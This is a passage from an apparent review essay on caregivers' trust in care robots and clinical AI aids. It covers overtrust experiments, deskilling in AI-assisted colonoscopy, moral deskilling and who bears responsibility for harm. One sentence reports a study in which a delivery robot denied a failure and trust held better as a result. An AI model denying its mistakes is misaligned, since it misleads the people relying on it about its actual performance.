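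These calculations still overstate the evidence because they treat every answer as independent. The 829 answers came from 24 people, and each figure in the table comes from roughly six of them. One unusually trusting participant could account for most of the nine bad recommendations accepted from the computer. Even a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person would raise the two-sided p-value for the computer's rise from 0.073 to about 0.18. The second and third games also involved different people, since those who began with bad advice never received it later.

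The paper reports further tests (p = 0.002) in which the group with the computer just after a change had the highest average error rate of four groups. Two of the other three groups had not experienced a change, so one would expect them to do better. The researchers also enlarged the experiment from 17 to 24 participants after publishing the first results, which raises the chance of a false positive unless the analysis allows for it.

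In the first game, by contrast, participants who had just met the system accepted more of the robot's bad advice (17.6%) than of the computer's (10.4%). The counts are too small to show that a robot protects nurses against a change in quality, or that it misleads them at first.

### A robot that contradicts the patient

People at home may respond differently. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, asked 176 online participants to imagine owning a family healthcare robot. Each watched a video in which Furhat, a robot head with a face, reminds a fictional user at 4 pm to take medicine that the user remembers being due at 5 pm.

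When asked what they would do, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. One would not take the medicine, and nine gave other answers. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's.

The researchers made four versions of the video. In two, the robot explained the conflict with details from its records, including an iPad and a family sharing account. In the other two, it only stated the time. The explanation reduced the share of participants who thought the user was mistaken from 50% to 22%, and raised the share who thought somebody had altered the robot's information from 5% to 35%.

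The robot's explanation did not significantly change what participants chose. When the robot explained itself, 52 of 83 participants (63%) followed its advice, compared with 61 of 83 (73%) when it did not. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a decrease of about 25 percentage points to an increase of 3, so an explanation might still have a useful effect that this study was too small to detect. Participants followed the robot more often when it greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and gestured (74% against 62%), but this difference was not significant either.

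Explanations had a clearer effect in a simulated evacuation. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained itself. The effects may differ because giving a reason for a route makes the route more convincing, whereas mentioning a shared account reveals how the robot's information could be wrong.

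Wang and colleagues describe their participants' choices as a tendency towards overtrust. That is hard to judge, because the story gives no way to tell which time is right. Medication schedules change, people misremember them, and a recent record is often better evidence than memory. Of the 63 participants who thought the user had misremembered, 55 followed the robot, which is consistent with that belief.

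The other participants' choices are more worrying. Of the 35 who thought the robot itself was at fault, 16 still chose its time, as did 12 of the 35 who thought somebody had changed its settings. A few may have reasoned that a partner had updated the schedule on a doctor's orders, or that an hour hardly matters. For a drug such as insulin, the sensible response would be to check the prescription or ring a pharmacist before taking anything.

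The study had no group that received the reminder from a phone or tablet. Participants saw the robot only on video, so all of them got its advice through a screen. The study is evidence about how people respond when a machine's record conflicts with their memory, but only weak evidence about whether a robot's physical presence makes them trust its advice more.

### Expertise, stakes or the chance to check

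Labour-ward staff accepted 13% of the robot's bad advice, while two-thirds of the people in the medication study followed a robot that might have been wrong. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that a robot's body may influence experts less. Expertise probably explains why the staff made few errors. But they rejected the computer's bad advice about equally often, so their low error rate does not show that a robot's body influences experts less than novices. To test that, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same task with both a robot and a computer as adviser, for example by having student nurses play the labour-ward simulation.

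The stakes do not explain the pattern well either. In the mock fire, people followed the robot more when there appeared to be danger. In a screen-based task, people became slightly more careful when more could go wrong. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had 16 people choose whether a simulated hospital robot should deliver medicines alone or under their remote control. When their trust was high, they let it work alone in an estimated 100% of deliveries to one room and 91% of those to several rooms, although it succeeded 75% of the time in both cases.

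Even with that caution, participants let the robot work alone more often than the scoring justified. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering it by hand earned 30. Letting it work alone therefore earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering it. Some participants may have delegated simply to save effort.

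A better explanation may be how easily people could check the advice. A labour-ward player could see on the screen that a room was occupied. The volunteers in the smoke could not see which exit was safe, and the people in the medication study had no prescription to look at. When people cannot check, it can be reasonable to follow a machine that seems to have more information, even if it turns out to be wrong.

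If this is right, a robot's advice is riskiest when it rests on something only the robot has measured. A nurse can easily reject a suggestion to use a bed she knows is taken. But if a robot measures a patient's temperature and reports that it is normal, she has to take it again to discover a fault in the robot's sensor. The robot's ability to collect missing data, one of its main advantages over a screen, could therefore make its mistakes harder to catch. None of these studies tested this directly.

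### Newer studies of staff and patients

Recent research on care staff has mostly measured how they feel about robots. Apart from the labour-ward experiment, the review *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* found two studies, both from 2025. In Estonia, Leoste and colleagues placed the wheeled robot Temi in a nursing care clinic for two weeks. Beforehand, 55% of 20 staff members rated it trustworthy and 10% untrustworthy. Only five people answered the second questionnaire afterwards, and three of them (60%) rated it trustworthy and none untrustworthy. People who disliked the robot may not have replied.

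In France, Vallée and colleagues introduced 30 healthcare workers to the robot Miroki, which a hidden person operated. Staff trusted it more when the researchers presented it as a character rather than a machine, and more still when its face was highly expressive. Neither change makes a robot's advice more accurate. Mangalindan and colleagues found that a robot's wording also affected trust. They estimated that people who trusted a delivery robot kept trusting it after a failure 88% of the time if it denied making a mistake, and 67% if it apologised and promised to do better.

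The French and Estonian studies did not test whether staff would accept wrong advice. There seem to be no experiments on family caregivers who receive advice from a robot. The closest evidence is about the people being cared for or advised. *Do you wanna dance?*, a study of six young adults who received medication counselling from a robot in a pharmacy setting, found reactions ranging from mistrust to readiness to follow the robot's advice.

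Older people may also forgive some errors but not others. As mentioned earlier, older adults lost much of their trust in a friendly robot that made a mistake with medication. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had a robot feed nine residents of an independent living facility and make deliberate errors, such as bringing an empty spoon or spilling food on them. Trust fell significantly among ten younger adults at a university, but not among the residents. With only nine residents, the study could have missed a real drop in trust, and spilt food is less alarming than a medication error. The residents, none of whom had used a robot before, also tended to judge it less on how well it fed them than on its cost or whether such a machine was acceptable at all.

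Almost all of these encounters were short. *Responsible Personalisation* describes a longer study by Van Maris and colleagues in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. If their trust came only from novelty, we would expect it to fall over time. A ward that tests a robot for one afternoon may therefore underestimate how much its nurses will rely on it a few months later.

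## What long use does to professional judgement

A caregiver who uses a decision aid every day for years may get much less practice at deciding without it. Critics worry that she will lose that skill, and with it the ability to notice the aid's mistakes. The best measurements are of doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and the results conflict. Nobody seems to have made comparable measurements for nurses or people who work with care robots.

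### What professional judgement consists of

Experienced clinicians recognise much of what they see without consciously working it out. Sánchez describes part of this knowledge as "illness scripts", which link a disease's effects on the body with its signs and symptoms and the people who tend to get it. A nurse who meets a breathless man with swollen ankles may think of heart failure before she has consciously listed the signs. If something doesn't fit, she slows down and checks.

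Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. That is why the labour-ward scheduler had to learn from nurses' decisions instead of from rules they wrote down.

Judgement also involves noticing things nobody has measured, such as an untouched breakfast, and weighing what the patient wants. A dying man may accept more pain if a lower dose of morphine keeps him awake for his daughter's visit, and a clinician cannot tell from his vital signs which dose is right for him.

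*From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation in Generative AI–Supported Nursing Education* summarises the nursing scholar Christine Tanner's widely used model, which divides clinical judgement into noticing, interpreting, responding and reflecting. An alert takes over part of the noticing, and a suggested diagnosis part of the interpreting.

Patricia Benner, an American nursing researcher, published the best-known account of how nurses acquire judgement in 1984. She interviewed and observed nurses, and adapted a model of skill that the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had developed from studies of chess players and pilots. It has five stages:

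| Stage | How the nurse decides |
|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules that ignore the context, such as calling a doctor whenever systolic blood pressure falls below 100 |
| Advanced beginner | Recognises features seen in earlier patients, but struggles to tell which matter most |
| Competent | Plans deliberately and sets priorities, usually after two or three years in similar work |
| Proficient | Sees the situation as a whole and notices when a patient's recovery departs from the usual course |
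| Expert | Grasps what matters without working through rules, and returns to analysis when a case is unfamiliar |

Suppose a 70-year-old man had bowel surgery four days ago. He is alert and breathing 20 times a minute, with an oxygen saturation of 96% without extra oxygen. His systolic blood pressure is 112, his pulse 90 and his temperature 37.9°C. These values give him a NEWS2 score of 0, so the standard schedule allows up to 12 hours before the next measurements.

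His nurse has looked after him since the operation. She knows that his blood pressure is usually about 150 and his pulse about 65, because he takes a drug that slows the heart. Yesterday he joked with her, but today he answers in single words and lies very still with his knees drawn up. She suspects that the join in his bowel is leaking and calls the surgeon at once.

She is right to depart from the score because she has evidence it leaves out. NEWS2 compares his pulse and blood pressure with the same ranges for every patient, while she compares them with what is normal for him. A novice might have thought the numbers were normal. Her decision would still be right if a scan found no leak, because the signs were worrying enough to justify the scan.

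An expert's immediate judgement can also be wrong, and it may feel just as certain when it is. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that intuition deserves trust only where situations follow regular patterns and people have had the chance to learn them from feedback. A nurse who has cared for many patients after bowel surgery, and found out which of them had leaks, is better placed to learn these patterns than one who transfers her patients and never hears what happened.

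### The argument that judgement erodes

The worry about long use can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Caregivers acquire and keep professional judgement by practising it.
2. Decision aids take over decisions in which caregivers would have practised.
3. Judgement that caregivers do not practise decays, or never forms in people who train with the aid.
4. Caregivers need that same judgement to notice the aid's mistakes.

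It follows that the longer caregivers rely on a decision aid, the less able they become to notice when it is wrong.

*From data to meaning*, an article on nursing, argues that judgement needs practice. It bases this on Aristotle's idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which people acquire by dealing with particular cases and cannot learn from a protocol. Benner's stages suggest the same. But more practice doesn't always bring more skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite a study in which trainees found more precancerous growths in the bowel than senior doctors did. The trainees' detection rate stopped changing after their first 300 examinations.

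One possible reason is a lack of feedback, since a doctor who overlooks a growth usually never finds out. A decision aid could mark what she missed, so some practice with the aid might teach her more than practice without it.

Whether a decision aid takes practice away depends on how people use it. A nurse who examines the patient before looking at the CONCERN icon practises as much as before. Sensors in a nursing home can take away much more practice. A night carer on fixed rounds sees residents on ordinary nights and learns how each one usually sleeps and breathes. If she goes only when a sensor rings, she mostly sees them when something may be wrong, and a new carer may never learn what is normal for each resident. Many of the Japanese services with monitoring devices had already given up fixed rounds.

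Defenders of decision aids reply that the time saved can go to harder decisions. The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which Sánchez summarises, provides good evidence of saved time. Among 105,934 women, it compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. Cancer detection was 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Radiologists could use that time for difficult images or for talking to patients. But the lower workload also means fewer readings to practise on, unless each radiologist reads for more women than before. In the Kenyan clinics, consultations were no shorter with AI Consult, so the officers gained no obvious time for other work.

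Caregivers need professional judgement to catch only some of these systems' mistakes. Anyone can see that a recommended bed is occupied. A nurse can catch a wrong number by repeating a measurement, which takes care but little expertise. She needs much more knowledge to realise that a plausible diagnosis of infection is wrong and that the patient has had too much morphine. If long use weakens judgement, the mistakes she would start to miss are plausible ones like this.

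### What happened to doctors who used AI in colonoscopies

The remaining premise, that unpractised judgement decays or never forms, is the easiest to test, for example in colonoscopy. An endoscopist, the doctor who performs the examination, moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

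*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Because of a trial at these centres, the software then ran only on some days. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

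Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations on days without AI (22.4%). That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

AI may not have caused this fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the data, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The actual increase was larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. Busier doctors may search less carefully whether or not they have used AI. The researchers could not check this because they had no record of how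 long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The patients may have differed too. The centres did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. This would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had become less careful and the software made up for part of the loss. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI could have helped to separate the two explanations.

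Much of the fall came from the five female endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Unusually high rates in one period tend to be lower in the next even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

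Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than "deskilled". Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. A lapse of attention harms patients just as much while it lasts, but should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

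Pedersen and colleagues tested whether any loss remained once the AI was gone. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because Norway's quality registry uses this measure and it needs no laboratory result. The table compares the results with those from Poland.

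| Study and endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the study could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and that experience could have hidden a loss.

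Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become used to its help, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew they no longer had it. The Norwegian researchers suggest that the effect fades once doctors stop using the software. Their measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which a less attentive doctor might be most likely to miss. And the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so if they largely ignored the software, they would not have come to rely on it much.

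A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors whose detection rates were high at the start continued to do well without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change, even though AI remained in use in the other rooms, much as it did on other days in Poland. However, the doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could again have hidden a loss of skill.

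These results suggest that a large, lasting loss among experienced endoscopists is unlikely, at least over months or a few years. They don't rule out a smaller loss, or a lapse of attention when a tool is available only on some days.

These studies provide less evidence about people who never learned to work without the tool. Every Norwegian participant had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had trained with AI and concluded, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that this training improved their later examinations. This supports the counterargument that doctors can learn from these tools, but the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could explain the result.

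Pedersen and colleagues had also expected doctors to learn from AI, finding more polyps with it and keeping that improvement after its removal. The less experienced doctors did find more with AI, but the improvement did not clearly last, so the software may help doctors find polyps without teaching them how to search. Their raw rate was 36.3% in the final phase, up from 31.9%, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Three of the seven did very few examinations in that phase, and these three had started with some of the lowest rates.

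### What a loss of skill would cost

Losing a skill matters when caregivers still need it, either because the aid is sometimes unavailable or because they have to catch its mistakes. Few nurses today can judge a fever accurately by touch, but thermometers are cheap and reliable, so patients are no worse off.

The formula for joint accuracy from the section on wrong advice shows how such a loss could go unnoticed. In that example, a clinician is right 80% of the time alone, and her tool is right 90% of the time. She accepts 95% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. Suppose that after years of use she would be right only 70% of the time alone, and perhaps also accepts more wrong advice:

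| | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Accuracy where the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any loss | 80% | 93.1% | 40% |
| After the loss of skill | 70% | 92.2% | 35% |
| After the loss, and accepting 70% of wrong advice | 70% | 90.8% | 21% |

Her accuracy without the tool falls by ten percentage points, but her accuracy with it falls by only one. A hospital that monitors only results with the tool would hardly notice the decline. It might find out when the network fails, or when an update makes the tool worse.

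The same figures also support using the tool. A clinician who has lost skill is still right more often, on average, than before she first used the tool, provided it is available at least half the time. Her loss of skill is a reason to keep her in practice but only a weak reason to take the tool away.

Some tools would get worse if caregivers lost skill. CONCERN works because worried nurses check patients more often. If nurses began to wait for a red icon before worrying, the program would have less to detect.

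### Why there are no such figures for nurses

No study seems to have measured nurses' unaided judgement before and after long use of a decision aid. Research on nurses and AI mostly covers nurses' opinions. The Egyptian survey by Alanazi and colleagues, for example, covered nurses' experiences and decision-making style at one point in time.

In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) asked 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul to discuss five scenarios, including one with a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation. The nurses said they would check the monitor reading and reassess the patient before deciding. One pointed out that nurses already question doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow an AI system without question.

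These nurses value their own judgement. But 35 of the 38 had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care, so most had formed their habits without it. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, and experiments show that clinicians accept a good deal of wrong advice.

Part of the difficulty is that nursing has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate. It is harder to count the times a nurse noticed that a patient had gone quiet than to count adenomas. One way round this could be to have resource nurses play the labour-ward simulation without advice before and after a year of working with the scheduler, and compare them with a similar group who worked without it. Even that would test only one kind of decision, and it would not show whether nurses had become worse at understanding what patients want.

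Hardly any observations exist for care robots. Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, quotes a caregiver from a nursing home in Suzhou, China, that tried a robot for dealing with residents' urine and faeces. Residents had to lie still in a particular position, and the machine rubbed their skin. "The job was eventually ours because the robot did not work well," the caregiver said. The staff could take the job back because they still knew how to do it. If a better robot had done the job for ten years, newer staff might never have learned how.

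### What caregivers gain from caring

Weaker judgement could harm patients. Some philosophers argue that caregivers could lose something too, even if patients did just as well.

In *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor (2011) argues that earlier writing on the ethics of care robots had neglected what caregivers themselves gain from caring. Caring has what philosophers call internal goods, which people can gain only by doing the activity. For example, a nurse can learn to care for a frightened patient only by caring for one, whereas she could earn her salary in another job. If a robot takes over, the caregiver may lose these goods even if the robot does the work well and the patient is content. Vallor concludes that effects on caregivers must count as well as effects on the people they look after.

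She considers these effects using three ethical theories. Virtue ethics concerns how caring affects a person's character, including her empathy. Care ethics starts from the relationship between the carer and the person receiving care. The capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, concerns what people are actually able to do and be.

Vallor argues that in some settings care robots could help caregivers continue caring or do it better. A daughter who gets up four times a night to turn her father may be too tired to be patient with him in the morning. If a robotic bed turned him, she might have the energy to sit and talk with him. But caring is hard work, and Vallor does not rule out that many people might hand over much of it once they trust the machines.

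In a 2015 paper, Vallor developed this worry into the idea of moral deskilling. Factory machines had made many craft skills unnecessary, and she suggested that new technologies could do the same to moral skills, such as seeing what another person needs and responding well. People acquire these skills through practice and need them to develop practical wisdom and good character. A nurse who relies on a program to remind her to ask about pain every four hours may stop noticing a patient's grimace between reminders, even though she still knows that pain matters. Vallor thought that technology could also strengthen moral skills, but she saw little in the market or the culture of the time to encourage this.

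*From data to meaning* argues that taking the act of judging away from nurses damages their moral agency, even if a decision aid's recommendations are accurate on average. It compares nurses with Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines left her too little room to deliberate.

Caregivers' own development is hard to accept as a reason for withholding a tool that helps patients. A man with sepsis is in hospital to get better, and he is not responsible for his nurse's character. If she would treat him better with the tool, he could fairly object to her leaving it off for her own development.

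The argument for occasional practice without a decision aid is stronger when it appeals to future patients. Hospitals already let trainees examine and treat people under supervision, even though a senior doctor might do it better, because otherwise there would eventually be no senior doctors. Practice without the aid could be justified in the same way if someone limited the risk to the patient and the practice preserved a skill that patients will need. There is not yet any evidence of such a benefit in nursing.

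Connie Ulrich and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2026 that AI systems are not moral agents. According to *A $2.7 billion robotic nurse industry is rising* (2026), a news article about their paper, they define a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and be held accountable, and they believe AI systems lack sentience, intentions and accountability, however caring their words may sound.

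Ulrich and colleagues worry more that AI will gradually change nursing than that it will suddenly replace nurses. Nurses may begin by accepting AI summaries without checking them, then hesitate to question recommendations that seem authoritative, and finally become passive operators of systems they don't fully understand. To prevent this, the researchers want nurses to help design the tools, and hospitals to disclose when AI has written a summary or suggested a treatment.

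Even if machines cannot be moral agents, it does not follow that nurses will become passive. A thermometer has no moral agency, and nurses do not defer to it about how to comfort a family. The predicted drift into passivity is a claim about how people behave, and *A $2.7 billion robotic nurse industry is rising* points out that the paper does not measure whether it has happened. The article adds that on an understaffed ward, some help from AI may be better than none.

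*Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* (Voinea and Wangmo, 2025) starts from similar concerns but asks what robots would have to be like to make care work better. It describes work as meaningful when it lets people use and develop skills, builds virtues such as empathy, serves a useful purpose and fits with the rest of their lives. Skill requires some independence, because a worker who follows someone else's procedure at every step has little chance to exercise judgement.

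Voinea and Wangmo do not assume that caring always improves people. Caregivers with too much work and too little support can develop "empathy fatigue", so easing their load may protect the virtues that Vallor wants to preserve. They therefore argue that designers should aim to strengthen caregivers' skills and virtues as well as reduce their burden.

A lifting robot could help or hinder a carer in observing residents. If it spares her back and she stays beside the resident during the move, she can notice that he winces when his left hip bends and ask him about it. If the nursing home gives her twice as many residents because of the robot, she may start the lift and leave for the next room.

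## Who is morally responsible when a caregiver follows the advice

A caregiver whose judgement has weakened may still be held responsible for a decision she could no longer assess well. Whether that is fair depends on what makes a person morally responsible. A court may decide differently, because legal liability follows its own rules.

### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that a person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over what she did and knew, or could have found out, what she was doing. If a patient jolts a nurse's arm and her medicine spills, she has no control over the spill. If a factory mislabels a vial, the nurse who injects its contents does not know what she is giving. *When Doctors and AI Interact* describes control as the ability to have acted otherwise.

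Both conditions come in degrees. Ignorance also excuses people only if they are not to blame for it, so if a nurse never reads labels, her not knowing what was in the vial is no excuse.

Suppose a doctor is covering several wards at night. A program recommends a blood thinner for a man with an irregular heartbeat but gives no reasons. He fell and hit his head that evening, but nobody has entered it in his record. The doctor has about a minute before her next call. She accepts the recommendation, and he bleeds into his brain.

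She did not know what the recommendation was based on, so she could not tell that it left out the fall. But she knew that blood thinners are dangerous after a head injury, and that a program can use only what staff have recorded. Asking the nurse whether anything had happened that evening would have taken seconds. Her ignorance would be a better excuse if she had needed to read forty pages of notes to discover the fall.

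She also had some control, since she could have rejected the recommendation. But control in a fuller sense requires being able to adjust a decision to the reasons for and against it. The doctor couldn't see the reasons and had only a minute, so she could decide little more than whether to trust the program. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a review, ties responsibility to this kind of meaningful control and notes that questions of responsibility become more pressing as devices become more autonomous.

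Someone may also be responsible for the time pressure. If the hospital put one doctor in charge of 120 patients, the managers who planned the shift limited her control and share responsibility for the result. When a person lacks control or knowledge at the moment of harm, philosophers look for an earlier decision, by her or by someone else, that took it away, a method they call tracing.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

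In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that tracing responsibility to a person can fail when machines learn. The maker of an ordinary machine is responsible for its design, and the operator for its use, because they can predict what it will do. But nobody writes out a learning machine's rules one by one, and its behaviour may change with new data. Matthias concluded that the maker and the operator may both lack the control needed to be responsible for what it does, which he called a responsibility gap.

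This argument is less convincing when a decision aid has a known error rate. The developers of an early warning score cannot predict which patients will trigger false alerts, but they know roughly how many alerts will be false. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool knowing it is wrong for one patient in ten knows that some patients will get wrong advice. That knowledge is enough to make its managers responsible for taking precautions. A gap in responsibility might remain for kinds of failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

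According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap. On his view, if responsibility for a harm leads back to a person, that person is responsible. If it doesn't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame, just as it would be for a death from lightning.

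When a hospital installs a machine on a ward, the people who chose it may owe a patient's widow an explanation, an apology and a change in how they use it, even if nobody deserves blame for his death. *Find the Gap* similarly argues that the people behind such systems should become more answerable to those they affect. It focuses more on helping people act more responsibly in future than on blaming them for the past.

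The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, which she called a "moral crumple zone". The human nearest to a system takes the blame for it despite having little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* (Kimani, 2026) cites Elish and Hwang's study of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, in which they found that accountability still centred on the nearest human even when people and machines shared control.

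A responsibility gap can lead to a moral crumple zone: when nobody clearly meets the conditions for blame, the person at the bedside is the easiest to blame. Nurses have some reason to expect this. *Electronic unified therapy record as a clinical risk management tool* explains that in Italian healthcare, responsibility for medication errors falls first on the nurse. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, a study of a planned nursing robot, one nurse assumed that she and her colleagues would be liable if they had not controlled the robot properly. Eleven nurses interviewed for *Are nurses and patients willing to work with service robots in healthcare?* were unsure how responsibilities would be divided or who would answer for a robot's mistakes. These interviews show what nurses expect, but hospitals may assign blame differently.

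### The unlucky nurse

The ethicist Mario Kropf uses a case called the "unlucky nurse" to examine these problems. As Kimani (2026) summarises it in *Cared for But Not Cared About*, a nurse writes down a concern by hand but does not update the electronic record, and a care robot then gives the patient a fatal drug.

Who is to blame depends on the details. Suppose a patient develops a faint rash after his first dose of a new antibiotic. At 2 pm, his nurse writes on the paper chart at the foot of his bed that he may be allergic and that a doctor should see him before the next dose. She means to enter this in the electronic record, but a patient in the next room collapses before she can. At 6 pm, a care robot checks the electronic record, finds no allergy and gives him the second dose. He dies of an allergic reaction.

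The nurse had a duty to the patient to warn whichever person or robot gave the next dose. She noticed a rash that others might have missed, and she wrote it down. If she knew that the robot used only the electronic record and she had a quiet hour before 6 pm, leaving the rash out of that record was a real fault. But she did little wrong if the emergency lasted all afternoon, or if the hospital had told staff that paper notes were enough.

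Staff on the ward kept two records, one of them on paper, and the hospital brought in a robot that used only the other. Hospital managers could foresee that a busy nurse would eventually write something only on paper. They had a duty to patients either to move the ward to a single record or to require that someone check the paper chart before each dose. They also had months to think about the risk, while the nurse was dealing with an emergency that afternoon.

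The designers owed patients a robot that did not depend on perfect record-keeping. It could have asked the patient about new symptoms or required a nurse's confirmation before the second dose of any new drug. Kimani points out that a medication system can dispense the right drug at the right dose without being able to judge whether the patient is well enough to take it. Designers who know about this limit should explain it plainly to hospitals and leave that judgement to a person.

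The robot had no moral obligation. Kropf (2026), in *From NAO to Super Pepper*, argues that current robots lack the control, knowledge and intention that moral responsibility requires, but adds that holding the humans responsible in such cases also seems to be a burden. People may say the robot "should" have withheld the dose, but only in the sense that a smoke alarm should have gone off. The obligation belongs to whoever built, installed or maintained the device.

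For Kimani, the case shows how accountability can shift to a nurse's duty to keep a machine's data up to date. That duty is reasonable, since nurses already keep records for their colleagues. But a colleague giving the second dose would probably have seen the paper chart or the rash. Before the robot arrived, a missing electronic entry was a small lapse that somebody would usually catch. It became fatal because the hospital had removed the person who would have caught it, so in this version the hospital bears more responsibility than the nurse.

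Luck also affects how people judge her. Suppose a nurse on another ward leaves out the same kind of entry, but her patient's rash comes from a new soap and he is fine. Both nurses had the same control and knowledge, so by those two conditions they deserve the same blame. In practice, one might face an inquiry while nobody notices the other's omission. Philosophers call this moral luck. A hospital that investigates only deaths will blame unlucky nurses and miss the problem with its two records.

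### If the robot only advises

Suppose the robot announces that the antibiotic is due and a nurse gives it. If she is the nurse who wrote the warning, she has both control over giving the drug and knowledge of the allergy. Giving it because the robot mentioned no allergy would be a much more serious failure than forgetting to record the allergy electronically.

If a colleague on the evening shift gives the medication, she controls whether the patient receives it but may not know about the warning. She could easily find out from the chart at the foot of the bed and the rash on the patient's skin. She is partly to blame if she doesn't look, though less so if the hospital has taught her that the robot's prompt means all the checks are complete.

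Between these two versions are arrangements in which the nurse approves or stops what the robot does:

| What the robot does | What the nurse controls | What her responsibility depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the dose | Whether to give the drug | Whether she knew of the warning or could easily have found it |
| Gives the dose if she approves | Whether to approve | Whether she had the time and information to judge |
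| Gives the dose unless she stops it within a minute | Whether to stop it | Whether she was free to respond in that minute |
| Gives the dose and then informs her | Nothing at that moment | What she could reasonably have done earlier |

A nurse's responsibility increases with how much control she actually has. If she must approve thirty doses in an hour, she has two minutes for each, including the walk between beds, so her approval doesn't show that she could have judged every dose.

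Some companies already sell a similar arrangement for phone calls. Kimani describes AI systems that call patients after they leave hospital, ask about symptoms and review their medication. A nurse chooses the patient, starts the call and reviews it afterwards. The developer, Hippocratic AI, says "the AI is the tool; the nurse is the clinician". Kimani replies that a nurse who finds a problem in a completed call still needs the time, information and authority to act on it. Some of these systems also select which details from earlier calls to keep, so the reviewing nurse may never learn of a symptom the patient mentioned last week. If she cannot correct the system, her formal oversight mainly determines who takes the blame.

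### Losing responsibility and losing the sense of it

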